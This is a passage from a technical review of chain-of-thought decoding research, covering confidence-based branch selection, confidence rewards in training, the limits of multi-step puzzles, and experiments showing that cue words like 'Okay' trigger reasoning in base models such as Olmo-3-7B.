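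But text can make an answer predictable without making it correct. The best evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured how well several confidence scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They didn't test Δ, but their scores also use the probabilities of the answer tokens. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, writing out a chain of thought raised accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4%, but the ranking score for the answer's probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Confidence rose after reasoning for wrong answers as well as right ones.

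To check whether earlier mentions of the answer were responsible, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 chains of thought from a test of general knowledge about images. They masked every earlier mention of the final answer and recomputed the answer's probability. Ranking quality rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the same model's 0.498 with no chain of thought. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So the worry about copying is well founded, at least for these models. The result on MathVista was less clear because masking random tokens there did a lot of damage, perhaps by breaking up the calculations.

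This doesn't contradict Wang and Zhou's results, because the two papers use confidence for different comparisons. Welch and colleagues compared answers to different questions, all given after a chain of thought. CoT-decoding compares branches for the same question, and only some of them contain reasoning. If reasoning raises confidence whether or not the answer is correct, confidence is a poor measure of correctness, but the most confident branch will still tend to be one that contains reasoning. The raised confidence would then be part of why CoT-decoding works, as long as reasoned answers are right more often than direct ones.

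Δ should therefore be less useful once every branch reasons. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, report something like this for instruction-tuned models told to reason step by step. Confidence in the tokens of the final answer tracked accuracy poorly, while confidence over the last stretch of the response tracked it much better. Agreement between samples also seems to remain a useful guide to accuracy when answer confidence doesn't. In Welch and colleagues' MathVista test, the share of ten sampled responses that gave the most common answer became a better guide after reasoning, with ranking quality rising from 0.35 to 0.68. Wang and Zhou likewise found that when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, PaLM-2 Large did better with a majority vote than with its most confident branch.

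### Answers without a fixed form

All of these results depend on finding the answer in the text. Luo and colleagues tested how much this matters by computing confidence on the words the model writes after "So the answer is", instead of on the last number or the last "yes" or "no". On GSM8K and MultiArith, CoT-decoding often fell almost to the level of greedy decoding, and on Sports Understanding it lost 5 to 12 points. The likely reason is copying, because once "5" has been given as the answer in a branch, the model will confidently complete "So the answer is" with 5, whether or not any reasoning came first. Wang and Zhou's procedure for PaLM-2 avoids this by going back to where the answer was first given in the branch.

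For many questions, no such place exists. A model asked what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common might say that they were presidents of the United States, or that they all occupied the White House. An exact comparison treats these as different answers, so their weights aren't added together. On the SQuAD reading test, switching from greedy decoding to CoT-decoding with the "So the answer is" rule lowered the share of responses that contained the right phrase from 42.8% to 25.7% for Gemma-7B and from 60.6% to 40.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

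GCoT-decoding tries to fix both problems. It keeps the continuation after "So the answer is" but multiplies its confidence by a factor that grows with the length of the reasoning:

$$S_k = \frac{\log(1 + R_k)}{\max_i \log(1 + R_i)} \times \Delta'_k$$

$R_k$ is the number of tokens in branch $k$ before the added words, and $\Delta'_k$ is the average gap over the continuation. If two branches both have a $\Delta'_k$ of 0.9, one with 40 tokens scores 0.9 and one with 2 tokens scores 0.27. The formula compensates for the copying problem by explicitly lowering the scores of direct answers.

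A bonus for length is crude, however. A 40-token solution loses about 15% of its score relative to an 80-token one for no good reason. Among responses that all reason, the longer ones may even be less likely to be correct. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 8,000 long chains of thought from a small reasoning model. Given a correct and an incorrect chain for the same competition problem, the correct one was shorter about 72% of the time. DeepConf, a popular confidence score based on the least confident stretch of a chain, mostly measured length and had no predictive value once Mallappa controlled for it. Those chains ran to thousands of tokens, so the finding may not apply to base models that write a few lines. I expect the bonus to help distinguish responses that reason from those that don't, but to be a bad way to choose between two responses that both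 reason.

To combine answers with different wording, GCoT-decoding converts each answer into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning. Each answer joins the first group whose original answer is similar enough, or starts a new group. The method adds up the scores in each group and outputs the original answer from the group with the highest total. Compared with taking the single best-scoring branch, grouping raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 15.3% to 21.8% and its SQuAD score from 41.9% to 54.6%. Wang and Zhou gained almost nothing from adding up scores across branches, which suggests that a single GCoT score is less reliable than a Δ computed on the right tokens.

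Confidence also worked poorly for choosing within a group. Outputting the most confident member instead of the founding one lowered Gemma-7B's SQuAD score to 48.2%.

GCoT-decoding beat greedy decoding on SQuAD by between four and twelve points for all three models that Luo and colleagues tested. The measure counts a response as right if the correct phrase appears anywhere in it, which may favour a method that prefers longer responses. On arithmetic, the table shows that GCoT-decoding beat the original method with Llama-3.1-8B but did worse with the other two models, and on MultiArith with Gemma-7B it lost nearly all of the original method's gain. Luo and colleagues attribute the original's advantage to its access to exact answers. Embeddings may also contribute, since they aren't designed to distinguish "14 apples" from "16 apples".

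Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, tried a variant of CoT-decoding on the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, with some random sampling within each branch. Exact matches on SQuAD fell slightly, from 27.6% to 24.3%, but the more confident half of the answers agreed with the reference answers better than the more confident half from ordinary sampling. Foodeei and colleagues found confidence a less reliable sign of quality for summaries of news articles, which fits Wang and Zhou's warning that the gap between two tokens could be less precise for open-ended answers. On programming problems, the variant raised the chance that at least one of two programs worked from 34% to 51%. That result is weak evidence about choosing between programs, because it counts as a success if either one works. More than half of the reduction in errors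 came from fewer indentation mistakes.

### Using confidence as a training reward

CoT-decoding takes about ten times as much computation as greedy decoding on every question. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) moves the extra computation to training. For each training question, the model writes ten branches and a program ranks them by Δ. The ranking supplies pairs of responses in which the more confident one counts as better. These pairs train a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the original model to write responses that score highly. No step uses known correct answers or human judgments. After training, the model answers with ordinary greedy decoding.

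If branches with reasoning usually have the higher Δ, they will be preferred in most of the pairs, and training should make the model more likely to start with reasoning. The results are roughly consistent with training building the selection step into the model. On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5 7B model already trained on reasoning examples improved from 53.7% to 58.6%, compared with 58.5% for CoT-decoding without the extra training. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B improved from 85.6% to 88.1%, slightly below CoT-decoding's 89.2%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Microsoft's small Phi-2 model improved from 54.5% to 61.1%, above CoT-decoding's 58.9%.

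The Qwen model scored about a point lower on MultiArith with either CoT-decoding or training. A simpler variant that trains directly on the pairs, without a reward model, left both Qwen and Gemma worse on GSM8K than they were without training.

Van Niekerk and colleagues found that training Phi-2 with a reward for confidence reduced the average difference between its confidence and its actual accuracy from 25.1 points to 19.6. Such a reward might have been expected to make the model overconfident. In one example, a model wrongly chose "fatigue" as what people gain by thinking hard about a new subject. Training left the answer unchanged but lowered its probability from 0.993 to 0.712. For the Qwen model on GSM8K, the difference between confidence and accuracy fell only from 42.9 to 41.9 points.

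Prabhudesai and colleagues reward confidence across the whole response, measured by entropy, so they don't need to locate the answer. Their training raised the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 76.2% to 82.3%. Rewarding the model only for formatting its answer correctly raised the score to 77.4%, so most of the gain came from something other than formatting. They trained on the test questions, but without the answers.

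Both teams warn that a reward like this can reinforce confident mistakes. In Wang and Zhou's sample of 100 questions, PaLM-2 Large's most confident branch was wrong on 28, and training on Δ would have ranked a wrong answer first on each of them.

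## How far the hidden ability goes

The web has many grade-school word problems, so a model could produce step-by-step solutions to them without much general ability to reason in steps. Wang and Zhou also tested PaLM-2 Large on artificial puzzles whose length they could control, to look for the limit of its ability. They used 100 puzzles for most difficulty levels.

### Puzzles with more and more steps

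In Coin Flip, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Web of Lies is a chain of statements about who lies and who tells the truth. The arithmetic puzzles are expressions of small whole numbers, and longer expressions or more deeply nested brackets make them harder. In Object Counting, the model has to count how many things of some kind appear in a list.

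| Task | Greedy decoding | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Flip, 2 people | 70% | 94% |
| Coin Flip, 3 people | 53% | 57% |
| Coin Flip, 4 people | 48% | 55% |
| Web of Lies, 3 statements | 76% | 87% |
| Web of Lies, 4 statements | 58% | 63% |
| Web of Lies, 5 statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Arithmetic, depth 0, length 3 | 39% | 56% |
| Arithmetic, depth 0, length 4 | 19% | 42% |
| Arithmetic, depth 2, length 3 | 8% | 35% |
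| Arithmetic, depth 2, length 4 | 0% | 16% |
| Sports Understanding | 58.8% | 58.0% |
| Object Counting | 36.0% | 39.2% |

Guessing would get about half of the Coin Flip puzzles right. The 94% accuracy with two people is far above that, but the 57% with three and 55% with four are close to what guessing could produce on 100 puzzles. The arithmetic results are easier to interpret because lucky guesses are rare. CoT-decoding solved 16 of the 100 hardest expressions, and greedy decoding solved none.

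Wang and Zhou conclude that the simpler the task, the better the chance of finding a correct path. That is true of accuracy, but on arithmetic the gain over greedy decoding is largest at the two middle levels of difficulty. The gain is 17 points at the easiest level, 23 and 27 at the next two, and 16 at the hardest. Greedy decoding already solves many of the easiest expressions, which leaves fewer for branching to solve.

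They also read the branches and found that the model could write correct chains of thought when a solution took one or two steps but began to struggle at three or more. On harder arithmetic, accuracy improved only when they tried more first tokens, so the correct solutions that did exist began with lower-ranked tokens.

Three steps isn't a general limit, though, since PaLM-2 Large's solution to the glasses problem took four calculations. Wang and Zhou argue that correct paths are common for the kinds of problem that appear often in pretraining data, and few texts describe four people taking turns with a coin.

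A simpler explanation would be that small errors add up over a longer chain. Suppose the model gets each person's effect on the coin wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others. Two errors cancel out, so after $n$ people the final answer is right with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2\epsilon)^n}{2}.$$

An accuracy of 94% with two people implies an error rate of about 3% per person, which would give 91% with three people and 89% with four. The measured scores are more than 30 points lower. Either the model tracks the coin much less reliably in longer puzzles, or CoT-decoding often selects a branch that doesn't track it at all, and we can't tell which from the accuracy figures.

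Larger models have more hidden ability, even on a task where their greedy answers are no better. Wang and Zhou tested four sizes of PaLM-2 on year parity. Greedy accuracy stayed flat across all four, while accuracy with CoT-decoding became almost perfect at the larger sizes.

### Lost coins and left-to-right arithmetic

On Coin Flip and Web of Lies, the model often simulated the process step by step but lost track of its state. In one puzzle, Millie and Teressa leave the coin alone and Conception flips it. The chain of thought repeats all three facts, then concludes that the coin is still heads up. Greedy decoding had correctly answered "No", so branching produced a worse answer here. In another puzzle, two of four people flip the coin. The response correctly states that an odd number of flips leaves the coin tails up, but miscounts the flips as odd.

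The typical arithmetic mistake was to work from left to right instead of multiplying first. Given 6 + 8 × 3 + 5, the model added 6 and 8, multiplied by 3, then added 5 to get 47. The right answer is 35. The written steps still came closer than greedy decoding, which gave 100.

Some of the answers Wang and Zhou present as correct have the same problem. For 3 + −3 + −9 × 1, the model adds all three terms before multiplying, and gets the correct −9 only because multiplying by 1 changes nothing. In a longer example, it writes −63 where the value should be +63, then switches the sign in the next line without explanation and reaches the correct answer, 41. So even on arithmetic, where guessing is unlikely to work, the model reasons soundly somewhat less often than it answers correctly. However, in the longer example it multiplies 9 by 3 before adding, so it can follow the standard order of operations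 at least sometimes.

Sports Understanding differs in that part of the difficulty is knowing what the question means. Wang and Zhou asked whether it was plausible that the baseball player Walker Buehler earned a trip to the penalty box. In one of the top branches, the model answered yes, if he was playing hockey. In another, it answered no, in the context of a baseball game. In a third, it answered that the sentence was grammatical and a reasonable thing to say. Wang and Zhou regard such paths as valid even when the test marks them wrong. On that view, the model showed no gain partly because it interpreted "plausible" differently from the test designers.

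### Prompting and tuning

The simplest alternative to branching is to add an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Wang and Zhou compared the two approaches on GSM8K and also combined them. The CoT-decoding results in the table use the weighted vote unless marked otherwise.

| Method | Responses per question | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, greedy | 1 | 9.9% | 34.8% |
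| Plain question, CoT-decoding | 10 | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| Instruction-tuned version, greedy | 1 | 31.2% | 67.8% |
| Step-by-step prompt, greedy | 1 | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt, self-consistency | 10 | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Step-by-step prompt, CoT-decoding, most confident branch | 10 | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Step-by-step prompt, CoT-decoding | 10 | 48.4% | 87.0% |

For PaLM-2 Large, one response to the prompt beat both ten branches from the plain question and instruction tuning. For Mistral-7B, one response to the prompt did worse than ten branches, but ten responses did much better. So if the goal is just to get correct answers, branching from the plain question is a poor choice. Branching is more useful as an addition to the prompt, and combining the two gave the best result for both models.

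With the prompt and branching together, the base Mistral-7B also scored higher than the 38.2% its instruction-tuned version reached with CoT-decoding. That tuning was light; *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) describes the tuned model as a simple and preliminary demonstration, trained on public instruction data.

The same report gave a slightly higher figure for the base model than the best result in the table, four months before Wang and Zhou's paper came out. Jiang and colleagues put eight example problems in the prompt, sampled eight responses and took the most common answer, which gave 52.2% on GSM8K. This takes about as much compute as CoT-decoding with ten branches. The examples normally used with this test include worked solutions, so a standard few-shot chain-of-thought test does detect the ability. Testing with the plain question adds evidence that the worked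 examples didn't teach it.

Few-shot tests have become less reliable for newer base models. Wang and colleagues tested five of these models on MATH-500, first with an instruction to reason step by step, then with four worked examples in the prompt, and finally with the same examples plus a fixed opening for the response.

| Base model | Instruction | Four examples | Four examples and a fixed opening |
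|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 35.2% | 38.8% | 67.5% |
| Olmo-3-32B | 46.0% | 44.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% | 47.3% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.2% | 52.3% | 83.0% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 20.9% | 38.0% | 38.2% |

With worked examples alone, Olmo-3-32B appears to solve fewer than half of the problems, but adding one or two words raises that to 87%. Qwen3-14B scored 20 points lower with the examples than with the instruction, probably because it imitates the examples, which are only a few lines long, when it could have written a longer and more careful solution. The share of a model's ability that the same test reveals can therefore range from about half to nearly all, depending on the model.

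### Do prompts surface reasoning or teach it?

Wang and Zhou argue that on familiar tasks, such as grade-school maths, prompts mostly bring existing reasoning paths to the top of the ranking. On synthetic tasks, they argue, worked examples do more to teach the model, which copies a procedure it would not have found by itself.

The results on GSM8K mostly support the claim about familiar tasks. "Let's think step by step" doesn't mention prices or discounts, so it can't have taught PaLM-2 Large how to solve the problems. If the prompt works by ranking step-by-step solutions above direct answers, branching should add less when the prompt is used. For PaLM-2 Large, taking the most confident branch improved accuracy over greedy decoding by 28 points without the prompt and only 3.5 with it.

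Mistral-7B doesn't fit as well. Branching added 15 points without the prompt and 23 with it. Self-consistency added nearly as much when used with the prompt, which suggests that Mistral needed several attempts because its reasoning was often wrong, even when the prompt got it to reason.

It is also unclear whether the prompt brings out the same paths that branching finds. PaLM-2 Large scored 11 points higher with the prompt than with ten branches and a weighted vote. Some of its correct solutions may start with tokens below the top ten, or CoT-decoding may have had a correct branch and picked another. The prompt may also make the later steps more accurate, in addition to changing how paths rank. Knowing how often at least one of the ten branches was right would help separate these explanations.

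The evidence that worked examples teach the model is weaker. It comes from Wang and Zhou's reading of the model's responses. In Web of Lies, for instance, the worked examples include the state after every statement, and the model follows the pattern. But Wang and Zhou's results on the synthetic tasks compare only greedy decoding with CoT-decoding, which doesn't show how much accuracy the examples add.

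The paper's examples also seem to blur the line between surfacing an ability and teaching one. With two people in Coin Flip, the model keeps track of the coin without any help, writing that it is tails up after the first flip and heads up after the second. Worked examples that show this procedure might therefore get the model to apply it consistently to longer puzzles, which is a real improvement but falls short of teaching something new. Similarly, the worked examples for Sports Understanding identify the athlete's sport and then check whether the action belongs to it. In one unprompted branch, the model does the same, noting that Neymar plays soccer and that the Stanley Cup is a hockey tournament.

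Examples can also push reasoning down the ranking. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, most of them tuned to follow instructions. When asked for only the final answer to each GSM8K question, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens in 43.7% of responses. With five examples that showed only answers, this share fell to 4.0% and accuracy fell by 5.7 points.

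Ariel and colleagues then repeated the comparison but left no room for reasoning, by writing the opening of the answer themselves and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. The five examples now raised accuracy by 2.9 points. So the examples themselves helped slightly, and did harm only because they kept the models from writing out their reasoning. This is good evidence that much of a prompt's effect comes from changing which kind of response the model gives.

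### What newer models do by default

The models in Wang and Zhou's paper date from 2023 and early 2024. Some later base models write out solutions without special prompting or decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, averaged 38.2% over five maths tests when Liu and colleagues gave it only the question and took its greedy response. With four worked examples, it averaged 23.8%. Their test of whether models answer at all doesn't distinguish reasoned answers from direct ones, but Wang and colleagues confirm that this model writes out solutions unaided. The openings they tried raised its MATH-500 score by at most three points.

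Qwen2.5's high scores on public tests call for some caution. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. The model completed the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures dropped to 0% and 2%. It has evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems, so it may be reciting some of its solutions to them.

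Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by generating random arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the training data. Qwen2.5's accuracy fell steadily as the number of calculation steps rose. Wang and Zhou found a similar decline in PaLM-2 Large, which, unlike Qwen2.5, does not reason by default. Making reasoning the default does not remove the limit on how many steps a model can carry out correctly.

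Other base models have changed less. Of the models Liu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, was the least likely to answer a question given without a template. With a suitable template, though, it wrote long solutions before any reinforcement learning, and sometimes stopped to correct itself with a "wait". In Luo and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B still got twice as many GSM8K questions right with CoT-decoding as with greedy decoding.

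Instruction-tuned models now tend to do almost the opposite and give long responses. Ariel and colleagues found that practically every response to a GSM8K question was long when they gave no instruction about showing working, and a third were still long when they forbade it under any circumstances. Using a language model as a judge, they found a real step towards the answer in 63% of the long GSM8K responses. Most of the others only added text such as a restatement of the question.

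This makes it harder to measure what reasoning contributes. Of 20 published comparisons between chain-of-thought and direct answers, only four prevented the model from reasoning in the direct condition. Ariel and colleagues tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on MATH-500 with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting seemed to add just 2.7 points over direct answers, but it added 16.0 points over answers that they cut short.

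Wang and Zhou's baseline, greedy decoding, has a mild version of the same problem because it doesn't always produce a direct answer. On the question about Janet's eggs, PaLM-2 Large wrote out the steps and reached $18 even with greedy decoding. The gap between greedy decoding and CoT-decoding therefore probably understates how much the written steps help.

Olmo-3-7B, a base model released in late 2025, produces both step-by-step solutions and direct answers. Wang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses to MATH-500 problems, using a prompt that asked for a step-by-step solution. Roughly one in six began with "Answer" on a new line, and only 14% of those were correct, compared with 42% overall. One problem asked for the number of students in a school where 834 students, two-thirds of the total, take music. After the "Answer" opening, the model wrote 1002 and stopped. After a different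 opening, it reached the correct total, 1251, in 335 tokens. The prompt may have encouraged direct answers because it also asked for a last line in the form "Answer:", but the model still skipped the requested steps.

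## Why direct answers come first

Wang and Zhou suggest that base models answer at once because most of the questions in their pretraining data were easy. Text that asks for the capital of France usually gives the answer straight away, and a model trained on many such examples may answer a word problem the same way. This explanation is plausible, but Wang and Zhou don't test it.

A test requires control over the training data. Wang and colleagues could control it for Olmo-3-7B because the model's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released the data, intermediate checkpoints and training recipe. They first looked for openings that lead to reasoning, then edited the data and retrained the model to see whether the effects of those openings would change.

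### One line break or two

The main prompt for Olmo is an instruction to solve the problem step by step, followed by a reminder to put the answer on its own line after "Answer:". The reminder has no full stop at the end, so most responses begin with one. The most probable first token is a full stop with one line break (average probability 0.38), and the second most probable is a full stop with two line breaks (0.24). In a sample of 2,000 responses, these two tokens led to very different responses.

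| Opening | Share of responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop, one line break | 56% | 24.8% |
| Full stop, two line breaks | 29% | 71.6% |
| Anything else | 15% | 45.6% |

After two line breaks, the model continued with "Okay" in 95% of the responses and then wrote out its reasoning. After one line break, the most common next words were "Answer", which usually leads to a bare answer, and "Problem", which leads the model to restate the task. In one "Problem" response, the model wrote that it should compute g(16), substitute the result into another function and simplify, but it stopped without doing any of these steps. Only 1% of the sampled responses that began with "Problem" were correct.

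On the 340 problems that produced both kinds of response, responses that opened with two line breaks were correct 47 percentage points more often than the others. This suggests that the difference in accuracy isn't just a result of the model opening differently on harder problems. Prefilling is a stronger test because the experimenter, not the model, chooses the opening.

### Finding an opening without an answer key

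Prefilling fixes the opening of a response, so only the probability of the continuation matters. If direct answers rank first mainly because of how responses begin, prefilling a good opening should recover most of the lost accuracy without changing the model.

Wang and colleagues search for such an opening in two stages. The first stage uses beam search to build openings of up to two tokens, keeping the 40 most probable candidates at each step. It then ranks them by average probability over 100 MATH training problems and keeps the top 20. For Olmo, these 20 cover about 86% of the ways a response is likely to begin.

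In the second stage, the model writes 16 responses from each opening to each of 30 training problems. The search then chooses the opening whose final answers agree most, meaning that they have the lowest average entropy. The entropy of 16 answers is 0 bits if they all agree, 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers, and 4 bits if they are all different. As in self-consistency, answers that agree are more likely to be right because there are many ways to be wrong. The search never uses the correct answers.

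For Olmo-3-7B, the search chose a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", which reduced the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. Low entropy is an imperfect guide to accuracy. "Problem" had the fifth-lowest entropy of the 20 openings, but the model gets only 6.3% of MATH-500 right when its response is prefilled with that word. Still, when Wang and colleagues tried 500 openings and marked the results against the answer key, the chosen one scored within 1.1 points of the best.

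For Qwen3-14B, a base model from Alibaba, the search chose "Alright" followed by a comma. The table gives the accuracy of a single response and the chance that at least one of 16 responses is correct. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard competition problems.

| Model and test | One response | One, with cue | Any of 16 | Any of 16, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2% | 77.9% | 94.0% | 95.4% |
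| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 51.9% | 56.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B, HumanEval | 50.2% | 69.8% | 90.8% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2% | 86.6% | 93.6% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, GSM8K | 84.4% | 94.7% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1% | 30.0% | 37.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, HumanEval | 86.3% | 82.6% | 97.5% | 97.8% |

On MATH-500, the two-token cue raises Olmo's accuracy to about the level of a version of the same model trained with reinforcement learning, which scores 75.0%. Sixteen ordinary responses from Olmo include a correct one for 94% of the problems, and the cue barely changes that figure (last two columns). The cue mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Qwen3-14B on AIME is an exception, but AIME has 30 problems, so each of those percentages is uncertain by seven or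 eight points.

The cues don't always help. The search used only maths problems, and the cue it found for Qwen3-14B made the model slightly worse at programming. A cue also doesn't have to sound thoughtful. For SmolLM3-3B, the search chose a paragraph break and the word "The", which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 7.6% to 68.0%.

Both prompts already ask for step-by-step work, so the "no cue" scores measure how well the models do when explicitly asked to reason. Such a request can have only a weak effect on a base model. Olmo-3-32B scored 46.0% on MATH-500 after "Please reason step by step", and 91.5% when the response also began with a paragraph break.

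Wang and colleagues got similar gains without supplying any tokens. They changed a single weight matrix in the model's last layer so that the model would produce the cue by itself with a probability of about 0.95. They calculated the change from ten training problems, choosing it to affect the model's output on ordinary text as little as possible. For both Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, accuracy was close to what prefilling the cue had achieved. Such an edit seems unlikely to have taught the models any mathematics. Reinforcement learning also makes these openings more likely, but in a similar test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), starting the base model's response with "Alright" recovered only part of the gain from training.

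### Disruption, length and wording

None of the random openings that Wang and colleagues tried worked nearly as well as "Okay". This is evidence against the idea that a cue helps merely by disrupting the model's usual pattern, rather than by prompting it to reason. A random token can even undo the benefit of a good opening. The full stop and two line breaks alone reached 76.6% on MATH-500, but adding one random token after them reduced accuracy to between 33% and 47%.

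Length is a more serious alternative explanation, because the cue raises the average length of Olmo's responses from 4,800 tokens to 6,700. These averages are a bit misleading. About one in eight responses without a cue reached the limit of 31,744 tokens, and those responses account for most of the 4,800 average. The median better represents a typical response, and it rose from 740 tokens to 1,488.

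Responses get longer with the cue, but length doesn't explain the gain. Some of the other openings in the search produced responses about twice as long as those after "Okay", and these did worse than responses with no cue. Wang and colleagues also cut every response off at the same number of tokens and graded what remained. Cued responses scored higher at every limit from 1,000 tokens up. Using the extra tokens for more attempts was less efficient. Olmo-3-7B needed a majority vote over nine uncued responses, with 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one cued response. Qwen3-14B needed 18 responses and 8.7 times as many tokens.

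If the cue works as a hint to be careful, a clearer hint should work better. Wang and colleagues tested this with GEPA, a program that improves prompts by having another language model read graded attempts and propose revisions. They adapted it to write the opening of the response and gave it the correct answers to 300 training problems, which their own search did not have. For Olmo, GEPA produced "Let's analyze the problem carefully." For Qwen3-14B, it produced a 64-token promise to structure each step, apply precise calculations and check the result.

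Both openings helped, but less than the two-token cues. Olmo scored 67.0% on MATH-500 with GEPA's opening and 77.9% with "Okay". Qwen3-14B scored 79.3% and 86.6%. GEPA was run only once per model, and a longer optimisation might have found a better opening. Even so, it's odd that "Okay" beat an explicit request for careful analysis, unless the word got its effect from the texts the model has seen it in.

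### Renaming "Okay" to "Chicken"

Olmo's pretraining ends with a stage called mid-training, on a smaller and more selective mix of text. This mix includes about 149,000 synthetic reasoning traces, which are long solutions, written by other models, that show intermediate reasoning and checks. Of these traces, 83% begin with "Okay." That would explain the cue, but the evidence is only a correlation.

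To test it, Wang and colleagues went back to the checkpoint from just before mid-training and trained three new models on different versions of the data:

- the original text
- a renamed version, with "chicken" in place of "okay" everywhere
- a redirected version, which also changed "Question:" to "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in a set of short question-and-answer documents

All the runs used the same document order and random seed. They used 10 billion tokens, compared with 100 billion for the released model, so all the scores are lower. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with each word placed after a full stop and two line breaks.

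| Opening | Original text | Renamed | Redirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

One of the problems was to factor ab + 5b + 2a + 10. Starting from "Chicken", the model trained on the original text made up a problem about chicken nuggets sold in sets of 6, 9 or 12. The model trained on the renamed text began "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved it. This model still completed "A chicken is a" with "bird", so it had kept the word's ordinary meaning. The model trained on the redirected text had learned to follow "Okay" with a question, so it ignored the factoring problem and wrote a new one about solving 2x + 3 = 5x − 4.

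The table shows 38.3% for "Okay" on the renamed text. Mid-training no longer contained the word, and its probability after the paragraph break fell from 0.15 to about 0.0000005. Yet when Wang and colleagues supplied it, the model reasoned as well as before, probably because "Okay" already improved accuracy before mid-training. Ordinary sampling from this model would almost never start with "Okay", so someone testing it that way could not discover that the word still works.

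Two results don't fully fit this explanation. "Hmm" opened only 13 of the traces but worked about as well as "Okay", so a cue doesn't need to be a common first word in that data. It may work because the earlier pretraining data also includes people writing "hmm" when they are thinking. Accuracy without any cue also rose after both edits, possibly because the edited models started more of their responses with a solution, but the experiment can't establish that this was the cause.

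The main result held in several repetitions. With the full 100 billion tokens, renaming raised "Chicken" from 18.2% to 76.9%, slightly above "Okay" at 75.1%. Renaming "Alright" to "Duck" in Olmo's data had a similar effect. In SmolLM3-3B, where reasoning traces made up only 0.55% of the training tokens, a change at about 1,500 places raised "Chicken" from 1.1% to 11.7%. When Wang and colleagues increased the traces to 10%, "Chicken" rose from 1.4% to 25.8%.

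In SmolLM3, a cue word's effect also depends heavily on the text before it. After the redirection in the 10% mix, "Okay" scored 2.4% following a paragraph break but 25.0% following the marker that opens a block of reasoning in the model's training data. The model can learn different continuations for the same word in different contexts.

### "Think duck duck goose"

Instructions in the prompt seem to work partly in the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the 10-billion-token mix, retrained Olmo, and tested two versions of the prompt with no supplied opening. "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% on the original data to 16.5% on the edited data, and "Think step by step" rose from 12.2% to 14.9%.

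The nonsense phrase became at least as useful as the real one. The scores are low, so we can't tell from them how a stronger model would respond. But the result is a reason to doubt that "Let's think step by step" works only because the model understands the request. Part of its effect probably comes from the kind of text that tends to follow those words. This would fit Wang and Zhou's view that prompts on familiar tasks bring existing reasoning to the top of the ranking.

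### Models without a cue

Llama-3.1-8B is the main counterexample, since no tested opening worked for it. With the prompt used for Olmo, 94% of its responses contained no answer that the grading program could find. The opening whose responses agreed most was the end-of-text token, presumably because empty responses are identical. With worked examples in the prompt, every cue made the model slightly worse. First-token branching did help it on easier problems, so it may have good openings for particular questions but none that works for all of them.

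Wang and colleagues say that the effects they found may be especially strong in Olmo and SmolLM3, because both models trained on traces that repeatedly pair the same few openings with reasoning. I would add that some of the traces came from models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, so Olmo is not a clean example of reasoning that arises from ordinary text. PaLM-2 and Mistral-7B are better examples of this, since they came out before the models that wrote those traces. But we know less about why they answer directly, because nobody has been able to edit their data and retrain them.

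The edits show that a model learns from its data which openings go with reasoning. They didn't vary how easy the training questions were, so they don't test that part of Wang and Zhou's conjecture.

### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues also compared the model's hidden states while it wrote a response with those while it read training documents. They collected 48,496 states from 12,738 documents, sorted by type. For a given point in a response, they found the ten most similar states in the collection and counted how many came from each type of document.

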